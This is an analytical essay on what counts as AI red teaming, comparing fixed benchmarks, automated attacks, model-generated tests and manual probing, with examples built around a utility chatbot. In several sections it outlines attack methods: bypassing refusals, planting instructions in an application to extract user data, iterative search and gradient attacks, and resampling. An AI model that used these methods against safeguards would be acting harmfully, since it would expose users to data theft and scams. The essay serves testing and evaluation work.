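# Whether benchmarks, automated attacks and model-generated tests count as AI red teaming

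## What red teaming meant before AI, and the kinds of test now given the name

Red teaming means testing a system by playing its adversary. The term began in military exercises and passed into cybersecurity, and AI developers now use it to describe how they checked a model before release. People disagree about which tests it covers. A developer who says its model "was red teamed" may mean that specialists spent weeks trying to break it, or that somebody ran a prepared list of prompts through it once and counted the bad answers.

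Practitioners also describe red teaming in different ways. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, participants from outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Others emphasized catching harmful content before the public sees it. One participant in an oversight role belonged to a team that works from a predetermined list of keywords, which limits the harms the team looks for.

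### The military and security meanings

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University traces the popular use of the term in the United States to Cold War simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Military usage has since changed somewhat. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques to help somebody make a better decision or a more robust product. The Ministry cites the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that the government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty, and suggests that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. In such an exercise, someone outside the planning reads the case and looks for faulty assumptions, but nobody attacks anything.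 The Ministry calls a team that takes an adversary's viewpoint a "red cell", and notes that people often confuse the two.

American doctrine is similar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a note on red teams in May 2016. In *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the Federation of American Scientists summarised the note as a call for independent experts to challenge assumptions and counter groupthink while commanders are still planning.

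The original military meaning therefore only partly settles what counts as red teaming. In both documents the critics are human, and the British techniques are meant to correct human bias. But the 2021 handbook had already loosened the requirement of a separate team. Formal red teams took time to assemble and often cost more than was available, so the Ministry promoted a "red team mindset" that anyone could apply to everyday problems. The term was expanding to cover cheaper substitutes in a field unrelated to language models.

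Red teaming in cybersecurity still involves simulating an adversary, but the field distinguishes it more clearly from other kinds of test. A company can buy a vulnerability scan, a penetration test or a red-team exercise to assess its network's security, and the standards distinguish these services partly by who or what does the work.

In a vulnerability scan, a program identifies the operating systems and main applications running on each machine, then matches them with a database of known weaknesses (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*). This is a quick way to find outdated software, missing patches and bad settings. However, several weaknesses that each look minor may add up to a serious one, and scanners cannot detect weaknesses that appear only when an attacker combines several steps. The Center for Internet Security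 (CIS), a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security controls, calls this kind of testing "exclusively automated scanning", with people sometimes checking the findings by hand. Scarfone and colleagues give people a larger role because scanners raise many false alarms and an expert has to interpret the output, mostly after the program has finished.

In a penetration test, people run the attack. They agree rules with the owner, gather information about the target (often with a scanner), and then try to exploit what they have found. Scarfone and colleagues describe a loop in which a successful exploit may give the testers only a little more access or knowledge, which they use to look around again and choose their next move. Working by hand, testers can find new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss, though much more slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology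 (NIST) also distinguishes penetration testing from scanning. In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, it writes that penetration testing "goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning" and is done by "agents and teams" with demonstrable skill. NIST describes independent testers as "individuals or groups", which suggests that "agents" here means people rather than software.

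A red-team exercise tests a whole organisation rather than just a system. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as "a group of people" authorised to emulate an adversary's attack, and its entry for *red team exercise* adds that the exercise must reflect real-world conditions. The team may telephone an employee under a false pretext as well as attack the software, because the aim is to learn whether the organisation, including its defenders, would withstand the attempt. CIS also characterises a red-team exercise as one in which the team imitates the known methods of a specific adversary or class of adversaries.

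On these definitions, software running by itself can deliver a scan but neither of the other two services. People have misapplied the terms despite having written definitions, and the name "red teaming" has carried prestige. CIS complains that people use "penetration testing" and "vulnerability testing" interchangeably. The Cyber Scheme's *Red Team Definition*, a set of standard descriptions that a British industry working group agreed on, says that buyers tend to believe red teaming is simply "better" than penetration testing and so fail to ask for what they need.

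### How the word reached AI

AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity and changed the activity it described. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of attendees signed up to test eight large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Participants typed prompts to complete challenges such as getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objected that such work is closer to stress testing than to security red teaming, in which the tester breaks into something. It added that a definition based on prompting leaves out model theft, training-data poisoning and all AI systems that do not take instructions in ordinary language. Some companies, including Google and NVIDIA, already tested more widely, according to CSET.

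In October, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the term for any "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's faults and weak points. President Biden signed the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order states that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, but it does not specify who or what must do it. Testing by specialists could therefore qualify, as could a program or a list of prompts, if the effort had some structure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also read the order as broader than the security definitions, with adversarial attacks usual but not required.

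Specialists still have not settled what the term covers. CSET held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry, and CSET (2025) reported general agreement that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. A footnote in the same report adds that some red-teamers and researchers think the term now covers safety testing in which nobody emulates an adversary.

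Researchers define the term in different ways. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming, partly because security teams have mature tools and methods, AI teams know how models fail, and testers who also examine the ordinary software around a model will test the whole system more thoroughly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red teaming as one part of testing and evaluation. It also urges red teams to move beyond "static, single-turn automated testing", which implies that some people already call such testing red teaming.

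*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) says that more automated approaches "blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking". It contrasts them with the AI developer Anthropic's description of red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluations. On that description, a developer may build a benchmark from what red teaming has found, which is hard to reconcile with counting the benchmark itself as red teaming.

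### Four kinds of test

Suppose an electricity supplier is preparing a customer-service chatbot that can look up accounts. The chatbot must not reveal account data to anyone who has not proved that the account is theirs. Before launch, the supplier might test this in any of the following ways and call it red teaming.

It could use a *fixed test suite*, also called a benchmark, which is a set of prompts or tasks chosen before the test and given unchanged to every system. Here the suite might hold 500 customer messages, many of them improper requests for another household's address or balance. The supplier sends all 500, without changing any in response to the chatbot's earlier answers, and counts the replies that give data away. After an update it sends the same 500 again, so the old and new versions are easy to compare.

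An *automated attack* is a program that produces or alters inputs to make the target fail, with no person writing each input. For example, a program might ask a chatbot for account data and, when the chatbot refuses, reword the request and try again, keeping the changes that seemed to bring it closer to succeeding. Other automated attacks also run without a person but don't learn from the target's replies, such as a program that applies the same twenty rewordings to every request.

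In a *model-generated test*, a language model writes the input or the scenario. For example, the supplier could give a model a description of the chatbot and ask for a thousand messages from all kinds of customers, honest and dishonest. The term specifies only who wrote the test, not how it is used. If the supplier reuses the thousand messages unchanged, they are a fixed test suite. If the model composes each message after reading the chatbot's last reply, the supplier is running an automated attack.

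Or the supplier could have a person *probe by hand*. Suppose the tester asks about a neighbour's bill, then about an invented customer, and the chatbot refuses both requests but in different words. The difference reveals which name belongs to a real customer. Nobody had listed this as a failure before the session, but the tester can decide that it is one, drop the original plan and investigate further.

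Two scales help to classify these tests. The first is adaptation. A test is *adaptive* if its next input depends on how this target answered the earlier ones. The second is how much a person decides, and when. The timing matters because people are involved in every test, since someone wrote either the 500 messages or the instructions for the model that wrote them.

| Kind of test | Does it adapt to the target? | What does a person decide? |
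|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | No | The contents, all before the test; nothing about the inputs during it |
| Automated attack | Yes, if the program uses the target's replies | The aim, the search method and when to stop, but no single input |
| Model-generated test | Only if the model writes during the test and sees the replies | The instructions to the model, and perhaps which of its messages to keep |
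| Probing by hand | Yes, if the tester is free to follow what turns up | Every input, and sometimes the aim itself |

The condition in the last row matters because a person who can only type in requests from a predetermined list adapts no more than the fixed suite does. The keyword team in *Organization Matters* is at least partly limited in this way, although people do its work.

The security services match this table only in part. A vulnerability scanner resembles the fixed test suite because it works mainly from a stored list of known weaknesses, while a penetration tester is a human who adapts. Adaptation and human judgement mostly came together in these older services, so there was little need for the standards to specify which of the two distinguished a penetration test from a scan. An automated attack that learns from the target's replies adapts as a penetration tester would, but no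 person chooses its steps. This is probably why the security definitions, though clear, have not ended the argument about AI red teaming.

### What a test result needs beside it

Whichever test the supplier picks, the result means little without a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what harm they want to cause. For the chatbot, the attacker might be a stranger with no account who has one evening to get a particular customer's address through the public chat window, or a dishonest employee who can read the chatbot's internal instructions. The employee may succeed even if the stranger fails. Security testers have long planned this way. Scarfone and colleagues separate outsider scenarios, in which testers start with little more than a range of network addresses, from insider scenarios, in which they start with roughly an ordinary employee's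 access.

A test also needs a *judge*, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The choice of judge can change the result. A program that flags every string of digits shaped like an account number will count numbers the chatbot made up and miss a street address spelled out in words. A clerk with the customer database open would catch both mistakes but could not read a hundred thousand replies.

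An *attack goal* is the harmful result that the tester seeks, such as one named customer's balance, and an *attempt* is one try at it. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of goals, judged successful. If one attempt in a hundred extracts the balance, the ASR for that goal is 1 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by goals. A *clean result* is one in which the tester finds no failure.

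People who disagree over the name hold one of three views. On the *human-adversary view*, red teaming requires people who think as adversaries, and tools only assist them. On the *adaptive-search view*, any attacker, human or machine, can red team if it adapts to the target, but running a fixed test suite doesn't count. On the *broad view*, all structured adversarial testing counts, so the electricity supplier that has only run its 500 messages can truthfully say it has red teamed its chatbot.

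## The view that red teaming needs a human adversary

Suppose the electricity supplier's only worry about its chatbot is that it might give account data to a stranger. A tester finds that the chatbot will tell anyone which streets the company's engineers are visiting that week. An hour later she finds that it will also explain how the engineers identify themselves at the door. A burglar with both answers could pose as an engineer. Neither answer breaks a rule, and a program that searched the replies for account data would not flag them.

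The view that red teaming needs a human adversary is based on sessions like this one. The tester chose what to look for and noticed a harm that was on nobody's list. She combined two weaknesses from different parts of the service, and judged the combination dangerous because she knows how people behave when an engineer rings the doorbell. A tool could have helped her by sending more questions, but someone would first have had to define a dangerous answer. On this view, a test without such a person leaves out the main part of the work, however many prompts it includes.

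### Interviews with people who attacked chatbots

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the most detailed account of this work as a human craft. It draws on 1,603 minutes of recorded interviews with 28 people, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave, then asked each of them for more names. The participants included a penetration tester, several professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

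The researchers used the interviews to identify five defining characteristics of red teaming a language model. It seeks the model's limits, is not malicious, is manual, is a team effort (in the loose sense that people borrow and improve one another's prompts), and requires an "alchemist mindset", meaning a readiness to mix things together without knowing why any of them works. One participant compared the activity to hacking at something with a machete. Most attacks were one-off problems with no clear stopping point, and people mostly planned during the attempt, drawing on intuition and experience.

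Participants also changed their aims along the way. One wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a story in which the characters discussed their feelings and hugged, and decided this was better. The example is trivial, but a tester who can change aims can also find harms they weren't asked to look for.

The "manual" criterion has weaker support. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already built automated attacks, but say they "were interested in the manual processes". They recruited people known for attacking chatbots in public forums, mostly by typing prompts, so they were very unlikely to find anything other than manual work. One participant reserved "AI red teaming" for the manual process, but another defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want, which a program could also do.

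When asked what they would call the activity, only four participants said "red teaming", while six said "prompt engineering" and others gave names ranging from "gaming" to "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming" after analysing the interviews, and they caution that formal red teams may work differently. Their study is good evidence of how one group of skilled people worked, but it does not show that the term applies only to work done by hand.

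Some of the participants' techniques would be easy to automate. One described a spreadsheet with attack approaches along one side and attributes such as race, gender and age along the other, meant to cover every combination. Others repeatedly asked for a new response. A short program could do either job, although in 2022 it could not easily have drawn up the spreadsheet's two lists. Inie and colleagues argue that people lose elements of the craft if they reduce it to an automated process, because so much of it depends on tacit knowledge. They may be right, but they had no automated process to compare with their participants.

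### What Microsoft's testers use people for

Microsoft's AI red team works on a much larger scale, having carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Three of the paper's eight lessons bear directly on what counts as red teaming.

Lesson 3 is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, so it offers little help when a model gains a new ability and nobody yet knows how people will misuse it. For example, the team's testers asked how a scammer could use a more persuasive model. They bypassed a leading model's refusals, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting automated system could hold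 a spoken conversation with a victim and try to talk them into a scam.

This was a proof of concept, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figure for how many people it would deceive. But it shows the order they have in mind, in which people first imagine a harm and then build a test for it. They expect such findings to lead to new benchmarks, and value benchmarks for comparing models on the same data. At Microsoft, other teams run the safety benchmarks.

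The separation is less clear in another of their cases. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the testers wrote descriptions of everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They sent each description to the generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Nothing in the account suggests that they changed the descriptions in response to the pictures, so their method was close to a small fixed test suite. The team seems to count it as red teaming because people devised it for one particular product and judged the results themselves. In Lesson 3, the team thus distinguishes tests more by whether someone thought afresh about the system than by whether the inputs adapted.

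The team's best evidence for human skill comes from testing whole products. In one operation, the testers identified functions inside an application, planted instructions that led it to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand. No single step would have extracted the data on its own, and a test of the model alone could have missed the attack.

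Lesson 4 is that automation can cover more of the possible risks. Microsoft was releasing so many AI products, with so many new abilities, that fully manual testing had become "impractical". The team therefore built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that supplies and rewrites prompts, runs automated attacks and scores the responses. It can use one language model to attack another, without a person writing each message. Testers can try far more approaches than they could by hand. They can also repeat an attempt enough times to estimate its success rate, which matters because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

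But lesson 5 is that the human element is crucial. The two lessons are compatible if lesson 5 is about who directs the work. Microsoft's staff choose the risks, design attacks on the whole product and interpret the results, while software sends many of the prompts. This position is much more defensible than requiring people to do everything by hand, and it drops the "manual" criterion altogether.

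In support of lesson 5, Bullwinkel and colleagues name three things that people contribute. The first is expert knowledge. They report that a language model can reliably judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, and that in several operations the team needed specialists to assess the answers. The second is cultural competence, though their own evidence here is mixed. When they tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. They still think that people from other cultures must help decide what counts as harm in those cultures, and that less widely used languages need more study.

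The third contribution is emotional intelligence, which they illustrate with users in distress. Testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing someone who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or intended self-harm. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. It has good reason to want people for this, since a reply can be polite, accurate and free of forbidden words and still be a terrible thing to say to someone newly bereaved.

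However, the case mainly supports using a human *judge*, since a program could play the bereaved user and a clinician could read the transcripts. Bullwinkel and colleagues assert that only human operators can assess the full range of interactions users might have with an AI system, but they are reporting their own experience and did not run the same operation with and without people.

The distressed user also doesn't fit the word "adversary", since this user is not attacking anyone. The team deliberately plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and thinks harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who did not try to obtain it. A supporter of the human-adversary view can reply that the adversary is the tester, who is trying to make the chatbot fail, and that the character the tester plays may be innocent. That seems a fair reading, but it requires a very broad definition of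 playing the system's enemy.

### Deciding what to look for

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* goes further, describing red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and rejecting the idea that it is strictly adversarial. The paper's central question is what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure under real-world conditions. It argues that much of the testing now called red teaming could be automated, whereas "true red teaming" needs an alchemist mindset. The phrase "alchemist mindset" comes from Inie and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent evidence.

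The paper's better argument is that red teams should start work before anyone has built the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how someone might turn the proposed product against the people it should serve. At that stage there is no chatbot to prompt, so no one can run a benchmark or an automated attack. A red team at the electricity supplier might ask why a chatbot needs access to customer accounts at all, whereas every test of the finished chatbot takes that access as given.

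This is a strong reason to have people think critically about a project, but it is less clear whether it is a reason to deny automated tests the name "red teaming". The argument brings red teaming closer to the British military meaning, in which an outsider looks for faulty assumptions in a plan, and further from an attack on a working system. A language model can also read a plan and raise objections, and the paper does not compare models with people at this task.

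There is some experimental evidence that the choice of what to look for affects what a test finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite five sets of organisations' instructions for human testers into 45 versions, which varied in the kinds of harm they named and how precisely they named them. They gave each version to the same automated attacker, which wrote 100 attack prompts from it and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

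Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). The level of detail also mattered, sometimes in an unexpected direction. On one well-guarded target, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent of the time when they named something more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the specific requests triggered refusals that the broad ones avoided. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker model, more attacks succeeded but the main patterns held.

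The experiment supports the claim that an automated attack depends on what somebody told it to look for. If the attack finds few failures of one kind, its instructions may be partly responsible. The experiment does not test whether a human adversary finds more than a program does, because both attackers were language models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation "does not remove humans from the loop". That is true of their own experiment, in which people wrote the original instructions and picked the harms. But a language model did the rewriting, and the results do not show that a model would choose the harms any worse than people did.

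### Human testers who cannot attack freely

Practitioners often share this preference for human testers. In *Organization Matters*, an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, 11 of the 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate and performed poorly, and one said that robots lack the emotional capacity to understand harmful content. These are opinions about particular tools, and nobody measured how the tools performed. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) concludes something similar from earlier studies, in which automation widened coverage but lacked the contextual nuance and ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world harms.

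The same interviews, however, contain the best evidence that human testers are not enough. One expert wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a government list. Another participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. A third, working on weather-forecasting software, found a basic design flaw that the defenders could not repair, and angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers had already built defences.

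All of these testers were human, and some were free to think as adversaries until someone stopped them. A developer could follow a rule that only people can red team and still have nobody seriously trying to break its system.

Another argument for the human-adversary view is that automation can erode the expertise that later tests will depend on, as Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. An employer who automates to run more tests for less money treats testers' time as a cost to cut, and so has little reason to develop their skills or let them shape the work. Wider use of standard attacks may also leave less room for tactics suited to a particular system.

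Zhang and colleagues draw their evidence from content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. Moderators develop specialised knowledge over time, such as how to recognise terrorist material. When platforms automated part of the work to save money, they expected moderators to keep up with a faster flow of posts without more support, which may have contributed to high staff turnover. Zhang and colleagues fear the same will happen in red teaming. They still recommend some automation, such as tools that produce variations on an expert's prompts or introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually.

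The comparison is plausible but loose, because moderators apply a policy to posts other people have written, while red teamers invent their own attacks. Zhang and colleagues also do not measure whether any red team lost skill after it automated. Automation seems instead to have given one team in *Organization Matters* more influence, perhaps because the testers had chosen the tool themselves and knew what they wanted from it. A participant on that team used ChatGPT to turn a few good examples into the large amounts of convincing misinformation they needed to test a model. The small red team, which had been at a disadvantage against a larger group of defenders, eventually began to lead the exercises.

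### Whether the worker should define the work

The main objection to the human-adversary view is that it defines red teaming by who does it rather than by what it achieves. If a person and a program send the supplier's chatbot the same twelve messages and both obtain a neighbour's address, the supplier learns the same thing and must make the same repair, but on this view only the person has red teamed the chatbot. The view would also count an inattentive contractor working from a keyword list as a red teamer while excluding a program that found forty serious failures.

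Researchers' usage also counts against the view. Of the 228 works on AI red teaming that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 describe automated approaches. The search terms included "automated red-teaming", which will have raised that number, but many researchers clearly see no contradiction in the phrase.

One possible reply is that "human" is shorthand for tasks that programs cannot yet do well, such as recognising a harm that nobody has described. This answers the objection but makes the definition depend on the state of technology. Inie and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2023, and Microsoft's count of operations stops in October 2024, so neither covers newer programs. If measured comparisons showed that newer programs could do these tasks as well as people, anyone who gave this reply would have to accept the programs as red teamers.

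A better reply is that people often name a process by who carried it out, and have good reason to when outsiders cannot inspect the result. If a journal ran an article through software that caught every error a reviewer would have caught, it still could not say that the article had passed peer review, because readers want to know that someone competent in the field read it and was free to object to anything in it. Readers of a developer's safety report are in a similar position. They seldom see the prompts or the replies, and a clean report has no findings from which to judge how hard anyone looked, so it helps them to know that a capable person was free to look anywhere.

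This reply works only if the person was free, which the testers with keyword lists and nervous managers were not. Supporters of the view would therefore do better to drop the demand for manual work and instead require that a person sets the aim, can change it when something unexpected turns up, and decides what counts as harm. Microsoft's operations would meet this requirement, including the parts that PyRIT runs. The keyword team would not, even though people do all its work, and neither would an automated attack whose owner starts it and then reads only the success rate. A tester who reviews an automated attack's findings once a week and adjusts its target is harder to classify, because neither Microsoft's account nor the interview studies specify how much direction is enough.

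## The view that any attacker counts if it adapts to its target

The adaptive-search view does not require a person to be involved, so it avoids the problem of how much direction a person must give. Real attackers try something else when they meet a refusal. On this view, a test is red teaming if and only if it can do the same, regardless of who or what runs it or how hostile its prompts are. The team with the keyword list fails this criterion even though its members are human.

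A test adapts to its target if a different answer from the target would have changed the tester's next message.

### How writers separate red teaming from benchmarks

Several published documents each support part of this view. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes benchmarks as "a fixed set of test cases". It says a key advantage of red teaming is that red-teamers can adapt the evaluation to the system by interacting with it and designing tests to suit it. It also accepts that attacks on language models may be automatic or manual. However, it defines a red team as "a set of people", so an adaptive program could carry out an attack but would not be a red team.

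The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes fixed benchmark tasks as an initial layer of risk assessment and red teaming as more effective at revealing a wider range of risks, though it notes that many harms may still go undetected. The safety frameworks surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) commonly require developers to evaluate a model's capabilities before adding safeguards and to analyse the remaining risk afterwards, and red teaming often informs that later analysis. This separates red teaming from the initial evaluation by timing, regardless of whether the test adapts.

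In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also contrast red teaming with "static benchmarks". They list automated red teaming as one type, alongside red teaming by experts and by members of the public. However, they define the automated type as generating adversarial prompts or test cases at scale, and do not require the prompts to adapt to the target. A program that wrote thousands of adversarial prompts in advance and sent them all unchanged would meet their definition but not the adaptive one.

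Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), researchers at the technology company Infosys, come closer to this view in their wording. Their paper, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, describes automated red teaming as a way to deliver "adaptive security evaluations" and repeats Microsoft's lesson that red teaming differs from benchmarking. It also lists several benchmarks that researchers use in red-teaming exercises. Red teaming can use benchmarks and still differ from benchmarking, because an adaptive attacker can take its goals from a fixed list and vary how it pursues them.

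Someone can agree that benchmarks are not red teaming without accepting the adaptive-search view. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teaming to go beyond benchmarks, which test the model alone, by imitating real attacks on whole products. This distinction concerns what the tester attacks, so a fixed list of attacks on a whole product would meet their standard.

### One loop for people and programs

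Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that human and automated attackers share a common structure. They treat human red teaming as one version of a general loop with four steps: propose, score, select and update. This supports the adaptive-search view, which would be hard to defend if the two kinds of attacker worked in entirely different ways, although the paper is about how to test defences and doesn't set out to define red teaming.

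Suppose a program tries to get one customer's balance from an electricity supplier's chatbot. A language model *proposes* ten requests, each framed differently. The program sends them, and a second model *scores* each reply from 0 to 10 by how close it comes to revealing the balance. Eight replies are refusals and score 0. Another asks for a date of birth and scores 2, and the last confirms that the customer has an account and scores 4. The program *selects* the two requests that scored above 0. It then *updates* the first model's instructions by adding those two framings and the replies they drew, and the next ten requests build on them. The loop ends when a reply contains the balance or the program has used up its budget.

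A person testing a chatbot by hand goes through the same steps, though less neatly. She proposes when she thinks of a question, scores when she reads the answer, selects when she decides which answer to pursue, and updates when she revises her idea of how the chatbot works. The penetration testers in the older security guides also followed this loop, using each bit of access to look around and choose their next move.

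Nasr and colleagues describe three automated versions of the loop, which differ in how they use what they have learned. A search-based attack keeps a pool of prompts and alters the most promising ones. A reinforcement-learning attack rewards the attacking model for each success and updates its weights, so the attacker itself improves. A gradient-based attack uses the target's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording should help. This requires access that someone using the supplier's public chat window would not have, so which versions make sense depends on the threat model.

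A fixed test suite has only the first half of the loop. Somebody proposed the supplier's 500 messages in advance, and a judge scores the replies, but the scores never affect the messages.

### A program that runs the whole loop

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built from several cooperating language models that can do much of this work. The user need only name a risk, such as "hate speech". One component breaks the risk into parts, such as coded language or the targeting of particular groups, and generates settings in which each might occur. Another then generates test cases, each with a description of the harmful outcome to expect if the target fails.

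A judge model scores each reply against that analysis. Selection differs slightly from the chatbot example because AutoRedTeamer chooses mainly among *methods* of attack. For each test case, a language model picks a method from a library based on the method's past success, the resources it used, and what the program has already tried on this case. Sometimes the model picks a rarely used method to test whether that method works. In the update step, the program writes the result to a memory that holds earlier test cases, each method's running success rate, and the sequence of methods applied to the current case.

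A second agent expands the library. It searches recent papers for promising attacks, writes code for them and tries each on a small set of prompts. If a new attack succeeds less than 30 per cent of the time, the agent reworks it. Zhou and colleagues started the library with four methods designed by people, and the agent added eight.

AutoRedTeamer was tested on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The requests were fixed, but the program could rewrite them in response to the target's behaviour. Against Meta's Llama-3.1-70B it succeeded on 82 per cent of the test cases, compared with 60 per cent for each of two earlier adaptive programs, PAIR and TAP. (The paper's tables give 82 per cent, but its text gives 86.) Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 28 per cent, while no other adaptive program exceeded 5 per cent. On Llama, it reached 75 per cent using only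 its four starting methods and 78 per cent using only the eight it had added. Some of those eight came from papers written by people, so the result doesn't show that the program can invent attacks without drawing on people's work.

The same experiment shows that adapting doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Zhou and colleagues also sent every target the same template, written by a well-known human expert. It succeeded on 63 per cent of the cases against Llama and 14 per cent against Claude, beating PAIR and TAP on both. The template's success ranged from 91 per cent on one model to 14 on another, which the researchers attribute to its inability to adapt. But PAIR, which does adapt, varied just as much, from 81 per cent to 4 on the same two models. The differences probably depend at least as much on how well each company had defended its model as on whether the attack adapted.

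In a second experiment, AutoRedTeamer started from the names of 314 risk categories and wrote its own test cases. Zhou and colleagues compared these with AIR-Bench, a fixed suite that people had curated for the same categories. On one small Llama model, the success rate was 21 per cent with AIR-Bench and 90 per cent with AutoRedTeamer. A large gap is unsurprising, because only AutoRedTeamer had refined its prompts against the target. But it had also written its own starting prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from adapting.

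### Procedures that are hard to classify

For this second experiment, the researchers left out certain methods so that other testers could reuse the finished prompts. Anyone who sends those prompts unchanged to another model is running a fixed suite, even though an adaptive program wrote them.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* calls an attack "direct" if the tester develops the prompts on the system being assessed, and "transfer" if the tester develops them on one system and uses them on another. A transfer attack adapts only to the first system. For example, a testing firm might spend a month attacking another company's chatbot and then run its thousand best messages on the electricity supplier's. The firm could truthfully say that an adaptive attack had produced the messages, but the supplier's chatbot would have had no influence on them. The same is true if the supplier searches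 for weaknesses in one version of its chatbot and replays the results on the next. The test becomes adaptive again only if somebody resumes the search on the new system, perhaps starting from the old messages that came closest to working.

A program that tries a fixed list of rewordings in order until one works is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier's program has twenty prepared ways to ask for a balance. It reacts in a trivial sense, because the chatbot's reply determines whether it sends another message. But if it had sent all twenty regardless, it would have extracted the same balances, apart from differences due to chance. Stopping early saves messages but finds nothing new, which is a good reason not to call it adaptation. The case for calling the program adaptive would be stronger if it moved rewordings that had worked on earlier requests to the front of the list, because it could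 then find more failures within a limited number of messages. AutoRedTeamer goes further by combining methods, which can produce prompts that nobody had put on a list.

Now suppose the program sends the same message repeatedly, relying on the randomness in the chatbot's replies. If each try has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1 per cent chance per try, the program has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, even though it uses no information from the replies.

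Two tests with the same average success rate for a single try can give very different results once the tester repeats the prompts, because the effect of repetition depends on how the chances of success are spread across prompts. If ten prompts in a hundred always work and the other ninety never do, ten tries at each still break the system on only ten. If each of the hundred works a tenth of the time, the single-try average is the same, but ten tries at each should succeed on about 65. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an experiment with 100 harmful prompts in which the researchers varied how random the model's replies were. The single-try average stayed mostly flat except at the most random settings, while the individual prompts' chances of success became much more varied.

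Resampling doesn't adapt, so on the adaptive-search view it isn't red teaming. This is awkward for the view because a patient stranger could attack the chatbot in exactly this way. Microsoft's repeated-prompt test for gender bias wouldn't count either. Supporters can answer that the threat model should still include repetition, and that a good adaptive attacker will repeat a prompt when it looks worthwhile. That seems right, but it means some realistic attacks don't count as red teaming when a tester runs them on their own.

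Adaptation is therefore a matter of degree. A program might change the order of its prompts, their wording, or its whole strategy. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a paper on training attacking and defending models together, describes automated red teaming as becoming more adaptive over time. In its account, language models first generated test cases directly, then researchers added search methods, and later attackers adjusted to the target's replies as they arrived. The paper criticizes even this last group for not continuously improving their own abilities.

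Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call an attack adaptive only if the attacker changes strategy to counter the design of the particular defence and has plenty of computing power to do it. Suppose the supplier adds a filter that blocks replies containing account numbers. An off-the-shelf program would react to each blocked reply without knowing why it had disappeared. That is adaptation in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't meet Nasr and colleagues' standard. An attacker who met the standard would know about the filter and look for information that it does not recognise. The standard makes sense for researchers who claim that a defence is robust, but as a definition of red teaming it would exclude many automated attacks, and probably many human testers who don't know what defences they are facing.

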